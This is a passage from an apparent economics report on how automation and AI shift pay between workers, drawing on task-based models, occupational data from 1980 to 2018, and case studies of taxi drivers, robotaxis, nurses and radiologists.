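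The model also assumes that customers will buy the extra output at the old price, even though production nearly quadruples. If the price fell by more than 56 percent, the 0.91 units would be worth less than the outside wage, and the newcomers would have no reason to join.

### AI that works alone and AI that advises

The two-task model has only two levels of skill and leaves out how colleagues depend on one another. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, include more levels of skill and the dependence between colleagues. They rank people by knowledge, z, from 0 to 1. Every job involves a problem of unknown difficulty, and z is the fraction of problems a person can solve. A solved problem produces one unit of output.

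People who get stuck can ask someone who knows more. Each question takes up a fraction h of the adviser's time, so one adviser can support

n = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − z)]

workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5 and the workers can solve half of their problems, an adviser can support four of them. With an adviser who can solve 90 percent of problems, the team produces 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units, whereas the same five people working separately would produce 2.9. Firms therefore give routine work to the less knowledgeable and keep experts for the exceptions. Extra knowledge is worth most to advisers, who apply it to many people's problems.

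The model represents AI as a large number of agents, all with the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work or advise, as people can, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. The table uses Ide and Talamàs's formulas with their illustrative settings, in which h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Case | Pay of least knowledgeable | Pay of most knowledgeable | Ratio |
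|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| AI solves 85% of problems, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| AI solves 85% of problems, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

Autonomous AI gives the best experts a cheap workforce. When the AI is fairly basic, these experts stop working with human juniors and supervise AI agents instead, so the juniors have to rely on less knowledgeable advisers. Beane and Anthony (2024), whom Ide and Talamàs cite, describe something similar in investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the juniors.

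Better autonomous AI also helps people at the bottom, because they can ask it for advice. In this example, the least knowledgeable person gains once the AI can solve more than about 71 percent of problems. The top gains more, so the ratio between top and bottom is still slightly higher than without AI.

In the model, autonomous AI always lowers the pay of a person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's. Computing power is so plentiful that some AI agents work independently, and the rent for an agent equals what it produces that way. A person with the same knowledge can earn no more than that rent. When the AI solves 85 percent of problems, this person's pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

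In the model, AI that only advises does not compete with anyone for routine work. Some computing power sits idle, so its rent falls to zero. The workers who use the AI keep the whole benefit, and the owners of computing power lose the rent they would earn from autonomous AI. Experts also gain less than they would from autonomous AI, because they have no AI workforce and may have to compete with free advice. Total output is lower too, so a regulator who restricted AI to advice would give up some production for more equal pay.

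These results assume there is more useful work than people and machines together can do. Ide and Talamàs show that if computing power outgrows the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would also lose instead of gaining.

The same AI can have different effects in different countries. People need more knowledge to become advisers in countries where the population is more knowledgeable or communication is easier. An AI that replaces routine workers in a rich country might therefore replace advisers in a poorer one.

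Most real AI systems fall between working alone and only giving advice. For example, software that reviews contracts by itself may still be unable to argue in court. Experiments that give workers an AI assistant mostly test AI that only gives advice. A finding that the weakest workers gain most in such an experiment does not show that AI agents working alone would also help them.

### Simplification

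A tool can also change who is able to do a task without taking the task over. *Simplification* means that a tool lowers the skill a task requires, so that less skilled workers gain most. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, treat it as a third channel beside automation and augmentation. In their model, what a worker gets done on a task is

output = time × γ × f(h, r)

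where γ is the general productivity of people at the task, h now stands for the worker's skills and r for the skills required. The function f measures how well the two match. Augmentation raises γ, simplification lowers r, and automation gives the task to a machine so that the worker can spend the time on other tasks.

In an invented example, f is h ÷ r for workers whose skill, h, is below the requirement, r, and 1 for everyone else. The task requires a skill of 10. An expert has 10 and a novice has 5, so they produce 1 and 0.5. A tool that raises γ by 20 percent increases their output to 1.2 and 0.6, and the expert still produces twice as much as the novice. A tool that lowers the requirement to 6 raises the novice's output to 0.83 and leaves the expert's at 1.

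Simplification is thus a form of augmentation that favours less skilled workers. When Althoff and Reichardt applied their model to AI, simplification produced most of the fall in wage inequality. They note that it resembles Ide and Talamàs's advice-only AI, which also helps less skilled workers with hard problems. Automating a job's expert tasks, as in Autor and Thompson's model, simplifies the job indirectly, but people no longer do those tasks.

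Althoff and Reichardt assume that people learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them. If a tool simplifies those tasks, workers build up less skill over their careers, which offsets some of the gain in output. This loss would not show up in a single year's wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues call tools expertise-levelling if they let a new group of workers perform tasks that used to require someone else's expertise. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. Previously, someone had to draw blood, a laboratory technician had to analyse it and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. Such tools expose the previous experts to competition and leave some of them worse off, so Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the tools as unambiguously pro-worker.

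Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that education can also make existing expertise less valuable. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Yet hardly anyone would call schooling bad for workers. He sees a contradiction in wanting technology both to spread capabilities widely and to make them more valuable, since expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce.

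The comparison is persuasive for pay gaps between workers, though Gans accepts that total pay could fall, much as an industry's total profits can fall when a monopoly ends. It is less persuasive for bargaining power, because people keep what they learn at school when they change jobs, while a worker who depends on a tool may lose the capability if the tool's owner withdraws it or raises the price.

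### When assistance widens pay gaps

Augmentation widens pay gaps when the people best able to use a tool are already well paid. If a tool makes the skilled worker in the earlier two-task example 50 percent more productive at both tasks but is useless to the other two workers, the skilled worker can earn up to 1.5 while the others still earn 0.4. The highest possible pay ratio then rises from 2.5 to 3.75, even though no worker has lost a task to a machine.

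Automation can widen the same gap if it automates the common task instead of the rare one. If AI did task 2 at a cost of 0.1 per unit, the skilled worker could spend both hours on task 1 and earn up to 2 × 0.65 × 0.9 = 1.17. The other two workers would stay outside the occupation and earn 0.4. Automation narrows the gap only when it removes the need for the skill that kept them out. Even then, they benefit only if the AI is cheap enough and customers want the extra output.

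Agrawal and colleagues suggest that engineers look for skills that generate unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. They cite Webb (2019), who found that verbs common in machine-learning patents, such as "predict" and "classify", are also common in descriptions of tasks that relatively high-wage workers do. This suggests AI may apply to well-paid skills, but it does not show that lower-paid workers could take over the rest of those jobs.

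Their main examples of augmentation that widened income gaps are computers and the internet. Both did things people could not do and were most useful to educated workers who could interpret and act on the information. They cite Barth and colleagues (2023), who matched American firms' software spending to their employees' pay and found that this spending raised the earnings of high-wage workers more than those of low-wage workers.

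Economists disagree about how to classify the technology in these examples, which makes the examples less decisive. Acemoglu and colleagues list office computers and software among the leading automation technologies of the past six decades. Both sides can therefore cite the same rise in inequality, one as harm from automation and the other as harm from augmentation. Agrawal and colleagues admit that the classification is difficult and take no firm position. The same computer could automate part of a clerk's job by doing the calculations and augment the manager who used the results.

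## Evidence from four decades of changing occupations

American offices and warehouses replaced ledgers, typewriters and card files with computers in the late twentieth century. Those computers could only follow explicit rules, so they mostly took over routine tasks such as adding up accounts and sorting records. The shift affected hundreds of occupations and began long enough ago for economists to see how pay changed.

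### Job polarisation

Routine tasks were especially common in clerical and factory jobs, which paid more than most service work but less than management and the professions. As these jobs became scarcer, employment grew at both ends of the pay scale, a pattern economists call job polarisation. The table combines some of the occupational groups in the data Autor and Thompson use, with pay adjusted for inflation.

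| Group | Hourly pay, 1980 | Share of employment, 1980 | Share of employment, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | $21 | 29% | 39% |
| Clerical and production workers | $15 | 33% | 21% |
| Cleaning, protective, health-aide and personal service workers | $10 | 9% | 14% |

Polarisation spreads out pay even if no job's pay changes, because fewer people earn mid-level wages. Real hourly pay also changed over the period, rising by about 40 percent for managers and about 16 percent for clerical workers, but hardly rising for production workers.

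Pay in routine occupations often didn't fall along with employment, though it should have if computers had simply reduced demand for routine work. Autor and Thompson attribute this to routine tasks being the expert part of some jobs and the inexpert part of others.

### Two kinds of clerk

Bookkeepers and stock clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers took over much of the bookkeepers' recording and reconciling, leaving them the problems that require knowledge of accounting. Computers also took over the stock clerks' price calculations and inventory reports, which were the expert part of that job.

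| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks, number | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Stock clerks earned 9 percent more than bookkeepers in 1980, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 percent more than stock clerks. Both jobs paid less than the average of about $16 an hour in 1980. By 2018, bookkeepers' pay had risen from 81 percent of the average to about 90 percent, while stock clerks' pay had fallen from 89 percent to about 61 percent.

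In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that firms can often shrink a better-paid occupation gradually by not replacing people who leave. Much of the loss then falls on people who never become bookkeepers, and these averages don't include their pay.

Two occupations can illustrate a theory but are too few to test it. The growth of warehousing, for example, could have created many of the stock clerks' jobs even without computers. Autor and Thompson therefore look for the same pattern in 303 occupations that cover nearly all American civilian employment.

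### Measuring expertise with rare words

They measure how much expertise a task requires by the words in its official description. Specialists use technical terms because they save long explanations. Two economists who meet at a conference will talk about "elasticity" straight away, but on a plane they will use plainer words until they discover that they share a profession. Technical words in a job description are thus a sign that the job requires specialised knowledge.

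A word counts as expert if it is both rare and concentrated in a few subjects. "Elasticity" meets both conditions. "Pernicious" is rare too, but it appears in texts on law, literature and medicine, so it reveals little about the writer's field. The scores come from a guide to word frequency in 60,000 samples of school and college texts:

score = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the word's frequency per million words, reduced if the word appears mostly in a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which means "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtract the scores from 100, so that higher numbers mean more expertise, then average them over the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also correct the scores of words such as "mop", which are rare in print but familiar to children.

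The measure predicts pay fairly well. In 1980, occupations with one standard deviation more expertise paid 18 percent more, and differences in expertise accounted for 32 percent of the variation in pay between occupations. (A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. Proofreaders and electricians are 1.3 standard deviations apart.) By 2018, the pay difference had grown to 36 percent. When Autor and Thompson compare occupations with the same share of college graduates, the difference falls to 15 percent in 1980 and 19 percent in 2018, so the measure captures more than education.

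The measure is inaccurate for some jobs. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, presumably because their task descriptions contain more technical vocabulary. Among managers, higher scores are associated with lower pay, which Autor and Thompson attribute to vague descriptions of executive work, such as "prepare plans". They expect such errors to matter less when they compare an occupation with its own past.

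### Matching tasks from 1977 and 2018

Autor and Thompson make that comparison using two government catalogues of job tasks, from 1977 and 2018. The wording of the same task differs between them, so a language model converts each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A 1977 task and a 2018 task count as the same if their numbers are close enough. Autor and Thompson chose the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

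They class 1977 tasks without a match as removed and 2018 tasks without a match as added. The effect of removal on expertise is

change in expertise = average expertise of the tasks kept − average expertise of all the 1977 tasks

Proofreaders, for example, became more expert partly because they no longer had to lay the proof and the original side by side. Dispatchers became less expert when they stopped rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

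The matching cannot always separate a new task from a new tool. File clerks might have entered data on punched cards in 1977, and in 2018 they typed data into computers. Autor and Thompson's method counts this as one task removed and another added, although both are arguably data entry. The catalogues also don't record why a task disappeared. A machine may have taken it over, or firms may have moved it to another job or country, or stopped doing it.

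### Which tasks go and how many

Autor and Thompson relate each occupation's wage growth between 1980 and 2018 to both kinds of change at once:

wage growth per decade = 0.175 × (change in expertise) + 0.334 × (change in number of tasks) + constants for 12 broad groups of occupations

employment growth per decade = −0.510 × (change in expertise) + 1.430 × (change in number of tasks) + constants for the same groups

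They measure expertise in standard deviations and the other changes as fractions. All four coefficients are larger than chance would easily explain.

| Change per decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations, number of tasks stays the same | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent, expertise stays the same | +3.3% | +14.3% |

Both patterns match the theory, but in practice automation changes expertise and the number of tasks at the same time. Suppose an occupation loses 5 percent of its tasks in a decade. If the lost tasks were easy and removing them raises expertise by 0.1 standard deviations, the equations predict that pay will barely change and employment will fall by about 12 percent. If the lost tasks were hard and expertise falls by the same amount, the equations predict that pay will fall by 3.4 percent and employment by about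 2 percent.

So an occupation that loses expert tasks does not necessarily employ more people, and one that loses inexpert tasks does not necessarily pay more. The simple version of the theory, in which pay and employment always move in opposite directions, holds only if the number of tasks stays the same. All these changes are relative to other occupations in the same broad group, so the equations don't show whether pay rises or falls in the economy as a whole.

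Changes in expertise are also only weakly related to pay, and on their own account for about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson could not tell how much of the change in an occupation's average pay came from existing workers earning more or less, and how much came from different people doing the job.

With expertise held constant, wages grew faster in occupations that gained more tasks, but the link between losing tasks and slower wage growth was too weak to distinguish from chance. A related 2026 study by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, finds that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people have the expertise to do them. In the job catalogues, 77 percent of added tasks were abstract, such as analysis and planning, compared with 20 percent of removed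 tasks, which is consistent with new work going largely to professionals and managers.

### A test using routine tasks

A correlation between tasks and pay does not prove that automation changed pay. Employers might, for example, redesign a job because qualified workers have become expensive. Autor and Thompson therefore predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its 1977 tasks alone, so later wages cannot have influenced the prediction. They had a language model label the routine tasks, then calculated how the occupation's average expertise would change if all those tasks disappeared.

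Relative pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. This is better evidence that computers caused the difference, but it is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Some occupations whose expert tasks were routine may also have faced more competition from imports, and accounting for the 12 broad groups removes only part of that difference.

The results for employment are less convincing. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no clear relationship with employment. The expected pattern appeared only after Autor and Thompson excluded telephone operators, office-machine operators, lathe operators and textile-machine operators, whose numbers had collapsed. The exclusion fits their model, which does not cover jobs that machines take over entirely, but it means the employment result applies to occupations that survived automation,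 which nobody can identify with certainty in advance.

### The rising reward for expertise

Changes in the tasks people do explain some differences between similar jobs, but only a small part of the growth in the largest pay gaps. Managers' pay grew about 6 percentage points faster per decade than cleaning and protective-service workers' pay. Over the same period, the expertise required rose by 0.008 standard deviations per decade in managers' jobs and fell by 0.011 in cleaning and protective jobs. Multiplying this 0.019 difference by the coefficient of 0.175 predicts only 0.3 of the 6 percentage points. An imprecise measure of expertise would make the prediction too small, but probably not by a factor of twenty.

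The growing reward for expertise matters far more. In 1980, managers were 2.2 standard deviations above cleaning and protective workers in expertise. The pay difference per standard deviation then rose from 18 to 36 percent, which was enough on its own to produce the whole increase in the pay gap between the two groups. Most of this rise went along with education, since it nearly disappears among occupations with similar shares of graduates. To explain the rise, economists have to look beyond single occupations to everyone who competes for the same kinds of work.

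Autor reports that between 1979 and 2017, the real weekly earnings of American men with a postgraduate degree rose by 43 percent. Earnings fell by 21 percent for men with only a high school diploma and by 25 percent for men without one, even though less educated workers had become scarcer, which should have raised their pay. Women's earnings rose at every level of education, though only slightly for the least educated.

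Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, attribute much of this to automation. They divide workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, they estimate the share of its work lost to automation between 1980 and 2016, roughly by adding up across industries:

task loss = (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

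Suppose a group earns half its pay in an industry where automation cut the labour share by 20 percent. Suppose also that the group's workers in that industry are 1.5 times as likely to hold routine jobs as the industry's average worker. If no other industry automated, the group's task loss is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 percent.

Groups with larger task losses had lower wage growth, and this relationship accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay between groups. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for weaker unions and firms' growing market power. They argue that automation raised productivity only modestly, which would explain why the productivity effect did not offset the displacement effect.

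The estimate covers only wage inequality between groups. Autor reports that growing pay gaps between education levels account for about 60 percent of the rise in overall earnings inequality from 1980 to 2017. If automation caused 50 to 70 percent of that part and none of the rest, it would account for 30 to 42 percent of the total rise. The estimate also depends on how well Acemoglu and Restrepo can separate automation from other causes of a falling labour share in an industry.

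These findings are compatible with the rise in bookkeepers' pay because the two studies' averages cover different people. The average for bookkeepers includes only people who still have the job, whereas the average for a demographic group also includes former bookkeepers who found other work.

### Following the same workers

Neither study follows individual workers. A bookkeeper who was 25 in 1980 was 63 in 2018, so most of the bookkeepers who earned $18.17 an hour in 2018 were not the people who had earned $13.07 in 1980. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses American Social Security records, which track the same workers' earnings from the early 1980s even when they change jobs.

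They measure new technology using only breakthrough patents, meaning those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. They then compare the text of each patent with the tasks of each occupation. They count a patent as labour-saving if it resembles an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. Finally, they compare workers with similar characteristics and past earnings whose industries and occupations had different exposure to new patents.

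The table shows the estimated five-year effects of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile. Because the records do not identify layoffs, "job loss" means that a worker changed employer and had an unusually poor change in earnings.

| Technology and workers | Earnings growth | Probability of job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving, average worker | −2.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Labour-augmenting, average worker | −1.3 points | +0.5 points |
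| Labour-augmenting, top 5 percent of pay among similar colleagues | −4.2 points | +3.8 points |

Labour-saving technology reduced earnings by similar amounts for young and old, high and low earners, and workers with and without degrees. Labour-augmenting technology mainly hurt older and highly paid workers, while those who earned less than the median of their peers had no clear loss. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the best-paid workers lost more because they were the most skilled with the old technology that was replaced.

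Yet augmenting technology increased employment and wages in the affected occupations as a whole. New workers who knew the new methods apparently received much of the benefit. Such technology can narrow pay gaps within an occupation, because the highest earners lose most, while widening the gap between that occupation and others. Labour-saving technology reduced employment and the labour share.

These estimates compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they leave out gains that everybody shares. Kogan and colleagues find some evidence of such gains. Among workers with the same exposure, those in industries with more new technology earned more. A worker's total loss may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

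### From computers to AI

In their patent study, Kogan and colleagues assume that machines replace people at routine tasks and assist them with the rest. That was reasonable for most software before 2020, but neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, can now write programs themselves. One of the patents they match to computer programmers is a 1998 method for training neural networks. They classify it as assisting programmers because they find it closer to programmers' non-routine tasks.

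The same problem limits what we can predict from the history of clerks. Kogan and colleagues apply their estimates to AI and expect it to displace mainly office and administrative workers, but they call this highly speculative. Autor and Thompson think their framework applies to AI as well as to computers, though they regard their historical evidence as illustrative rather than definitive. In their essay on AI, they add that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive. Bookkeepers' pay rose because computers could do the recording but not the problem-solving, and AI may be able to do both.

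## Case studies of drivers, doctors, nurses and lawyers

National pay statistics reveal little about how newcomers get into a job or what keeps them out, while studies of single occupations reveal more. These studies can show that an effect is possible, and sometimes that a particular technology caused it. But one case cannot show how common the effect is, and most case studies measure the pay or performance of one group of workers rather than the distribution of income.

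The evidence is best for taxi drivers, whose most expert task was automated more than a decade ago. There is less evidence for medicine and even less for law.

### London's street knowledge

London's black cab drivers have had to pass a test called the Knowledge since 1865. Candidates study 320 routes and memorise 6,000 places such as pubs and theatres, along with the streets within six miles of Charing Cross. This took 5.25 years on average in 2020 and 3 years in 2025, according to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025). TfL attributes the drop to a faster examination process.

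Digital maps give much the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. In the two-task model of Agrawal and colleagues, finding the way is the rare skill and driving is the common one, so automating navigation should bring in many new drivers. That is roughly what happened in London, but the newcomers did not become black-cab drivers. The law still requires black-cab drivers to pass the Knowledge, so most newcomers went into private hire, a separate licence category that includes Uber drivers and does not require the test. The Greater London Authority gives these figures:

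| Vehicles licensed in London | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cabs | 22,200 | 15,100 | −32% |
| Private hire vehicles | 49,900 | 89,600 | +80% |

Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that employment rises when a job loses its expert task. This holds for London if the occupation includes everyone who drives passengers for money, since the total number of vehicles rose by 45 percent, but not if it includes only black-cab drivers. Someone who studied only black cabs might conclude that navigation software had destroyed jobs.

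Navigation is one cause of the decline, but the Greater London Authority's *Taxi & Private Hire plans in the spotlight* (2025) also attributes it to the cost of buying and running a taxi. Applications for the Knowledge rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025, so it still has some appeal. The vehicle counts don't measure what drivers earn, and the best evidence on earnings comes from the United States.

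### Taxi drivers' earnings after Uber

Uber reached American cities in different years, so economists can compare taxi drivers in cities that already had it with those in cities that did not. In *Drivers of disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2018) found that after Uber arrived, taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to those of taxi drivers in cities without it, with no significant change in how much they worked. They got similar results when they compared taxi drivers with bus, tractor and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect.

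The average combines opposite changes for two groups of drivers. In the working-paper version, *Drivers of Disruption?* (2017), hourly earnings fell by up to 10 percent for drivers on a payroll and rose by up to 10 percent for the self-employed, a group that includes Uber drivers. Berger and his co-authors conclude that Uber moved income from payroll drivers to self-employed ones.

The employment estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Total hours worked rose by about 8 percent after Uber arrived, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of about 24 percent. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore does not rule out job losses.

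Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Driving the Gig Economy*. Estimates for payroll drivers leave out most of the trade, since the American taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 payroll drivers and 163,000 self-employed drivers in 2010. Estimates for all drivers mix those who drove before Uber with those who started because of it.

They instead use tax records to follow the same self-employed drivers from 2010 to 2016. They split the drivers into two roughly equal groups: those who earned more than $12,000 from driving in 2010 and those who earned less. The table shows the estimated effects four years after Uber's arrival. Some cities had capped the number of taxis before Uber came, and the table leaves out New York, which also imposed strict requirements on Uber's drivers.

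| Drivers already in the trade | No cap on taxis | Cap on taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Low earners: yearly chance of leaving | +6.6 points | about +4.4 points |
| Low earners who stayed: annual earnings | about −$600 | no loss |
| High earners: yearly chance of leaving | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| High earners who stayed: annual earnings | about −$1,200 (almost 7%) | about −$400 |

Drivers who stayed may also have driven more to limit their losses. Abraham and her co-authors use drivers' claimed expenses to estimate an increase of about 80 miles a week in cities without a cap, though they call this estimate only suggestive. If it is right, hourly earnings fell by more than the table implies.

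In cities with caps, Uber attracted at least as many new drivers, relative to the usual number, as it did elsewhere, yet existing drivers lost less, which a simple theory of entry doesn't explain. A plausible explanation is that the caps had left many passengers without a taxi, so newcomers served them instead of taking existing drivers' customers. In New York, where the city made it harder to drive for Uber, existing drivers' earnings even rose slightly.

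Annual earnings also leave out lost wealth. Some American cities limited the number of taxis by issuing permits called medallions, which owners could sell or borrow against. Quartz reports that the value of medallions collapsed after Uber arrived, leaving some drivers owing more than their medallions were worth. So part of the premium from scarce taxis had gone to medallion owners, who were not always the drivers.

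The gains from Uber went to passengers and to people who had lost jobs outside the taxi trade. Before Uber, few people who lost a job turned to taxi driving. One year after it arrived, losing a job raised a person's chance of starting to drive by 23 percent of the average entry rate, and after four years by 79 percent. Berger and his co-authors cite an estimate that Uber's standard service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it.

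This fits the case in which automation removes an expert task from a low-paid job, so that existing workers lose and people with worse options gain. But Uber also brought automatic dispatch, new prices and a way around the taxi rules at about the same time. The studies measure the combined effect, so they can't show how much of the 10 percent fall was due to navigation.

### An AI tool for finding passengers

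Taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, spend about 58 percent of their working time looking for passengers. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied AI Navi, a tool that predicts demand and suggests a route. Its developer gave it to about 500 drivers for free in December 2019. Uber and similar services were not legal in Japan then, so drivers found most customers by cruising the streets.

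Drivers chose when to switch the tool on and used it mostly when business was slow, so average search times make it look harmful (15.6 minutes with the tool on, 11.7 with it off). To correct for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver, accounting for the district and the exact date and hour. They also checked the result using the previous passenger's destination, which the driver does not choose. A driver who ends up in an unfamiliar district is more likely to switch the tool on, whatever the demand there.

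On this comparison, the tool cut search time by 5 percent on average. The reduction was 7 percent for drivers who had been slow to find passengers in the previous two months, and almost zero for the others. The productivity gap between the two groups narrowed by about 14 percent.

The drivers work for taxi firms and usually keep between 45 and 60 percent of their fares. If a less skilled driver spends 58 percent of the time searching for passengers, cutting search time by 7 percent allows about 4 percent more rides per hour. Pay above the guaranteed minimum should also rise by about 4 percent. This estimate assumes the extra passengers would not have taken another taxi. If every driver used the tool, they would all head for the same streets and might mostly take passengers from one another.

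AI Navi is an example of simplification. It brought no new drivers into the trade during the 29-day trial, so the study measures only the narrowing of the gap among existing drivers. Drivers had the tool on for only 5 percent of searches, and 319 of the 520 never tried it. Kanazawa and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to taxi drivers, though they suggest that a tool for spotting unusual contract clauses might similarly help weaker paralegals most.

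### Driverless taxis

Navigation software automates one of a driver's tasks, whereas a driverless car automates the whole job. The number of commercial robotaxis worldwide more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In California alone, its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides that month. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that they carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

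Self-driving taxis also reached London in September 2026. According to the Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026), nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private hire drivers are at risk there. Navigation software helped the private hire drivers enter the trade, and they would be the largest group to lose from automated driving.

The evidence on drivers' pay comes mainly from Gridwise, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' earnings. In the year to July 2025, hourly pay fell by 6.9 percent in San Francisco, 5.3 percent in Austin, 4.7 percent in Los Angeles and 3.8 percent in Phoenix, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent in places without robotaxis. By late 2025, drivers in most robotaxi cities earned more per trip than a year before but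 completed fewer trips per hour. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the studies of Uber. They cover a handful of large cities that differ from the rest of the country in many ways. Austin's public robotaxi service started only in March 2025, so a 5 percent effect by July would be surprisingly large. Gridwise warns in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

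The same Gridwise data suggest that drivers did not bear the whole cost. Over two years, the fee rate of platforms such as Uber fell by 17.6 percent in robotaxi cities, while it rose by 6.9 percent nationwide. Bonuses per trip nearly tripled in robotaxi cities and rose by 41 percent nationwide. Platforms may have given up some income to keep drivers and customers.

Hourly pay also does not capture all the harm to drivers. If robotaxis took a fifth of a city's rides and a fifth of its drivers quit, the remaining drivers could earn as much per hour as before, even though total driver income had fallen by a fifth. The effect on inequality would then depend on what the drivers who quit did next. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, but a few such cases do not show how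 many found work or how their new pay compares with their old pay.

### AI diagnosis and nurses' work

Medicine is the standard example of how automation could reduce inequality. Agrawal and colleagues describe diagnosis as a kind of prediction, because a doctor infers the cause from the symptoms. Medical schools select and train people largely for this skill, which is perhaps the main difference between doctors and other medical workers. Nurses, pharmacists and paramedics may be just as good at treating patients day to day or helping them through a stressful illness. If AI could make the diagnosis, doctors would lose much of their pay premium and these other workers could do more of the work.

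By a rough calculation that treats the median pay figures for May 2025 as averages, a 10 percent pay cut for American doctors would free about $24 billion a year. Divided among all registered nurses, that would be about $7,000 each, a raise of 7 percent. The median doctor would then earn 2.4 times as much as the median nurse, down from 2.8. The Gini coefficient would also fall slightly, because money would move from higher earners to lower earners.

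Whether pay would move this way depends partly on scope-of-practice rules, which define what each profession may do and under whose supervision. American states have relaxed these rules for nurse practitioners at different times. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used these differences to study pay. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours, while doctors earned more and worked longer. Routine check-ups for children cost between 3 and 16 percent more under the stricter rules, with no sign of lower infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

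This supports the argument that doctors' pay depends partly on restricting who else can do their work. States that relax their rules may differ in other ways, such as having a shortage of doctors, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The study also involved no AI. These nurse practitioners could already do the work and needed only permission, which suggests that a better diagnostic tool might change little in states that withhold that permission.

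*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the other half of the argument, that AI can improve the decisions of people with less training than doctors. It studied Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who in Kenya may diagnose and treat patients without a medical degree. The study compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool that checked their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

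The team included researchers from OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Patients' reports of recovery did not clearly differ between the groups. The study also did not measure pay, which is a more important limitation for understanding inequality. The clinical officers already had the right to diagnose, so the tool made them better at their job but did not qualify them for a better-paid one. Penda could use the benefit to raise wages, lower prices or increase profits.

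### Radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that in 2025 radiology was the second-best-paid medical specialty in the United States, with an average income of $520,000. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and vacancy rates were at all-time highs. Average income was 48 percent higher than in 2015, but consumer prices had risen by about 36 percent, so the real increase was about 9 percent.

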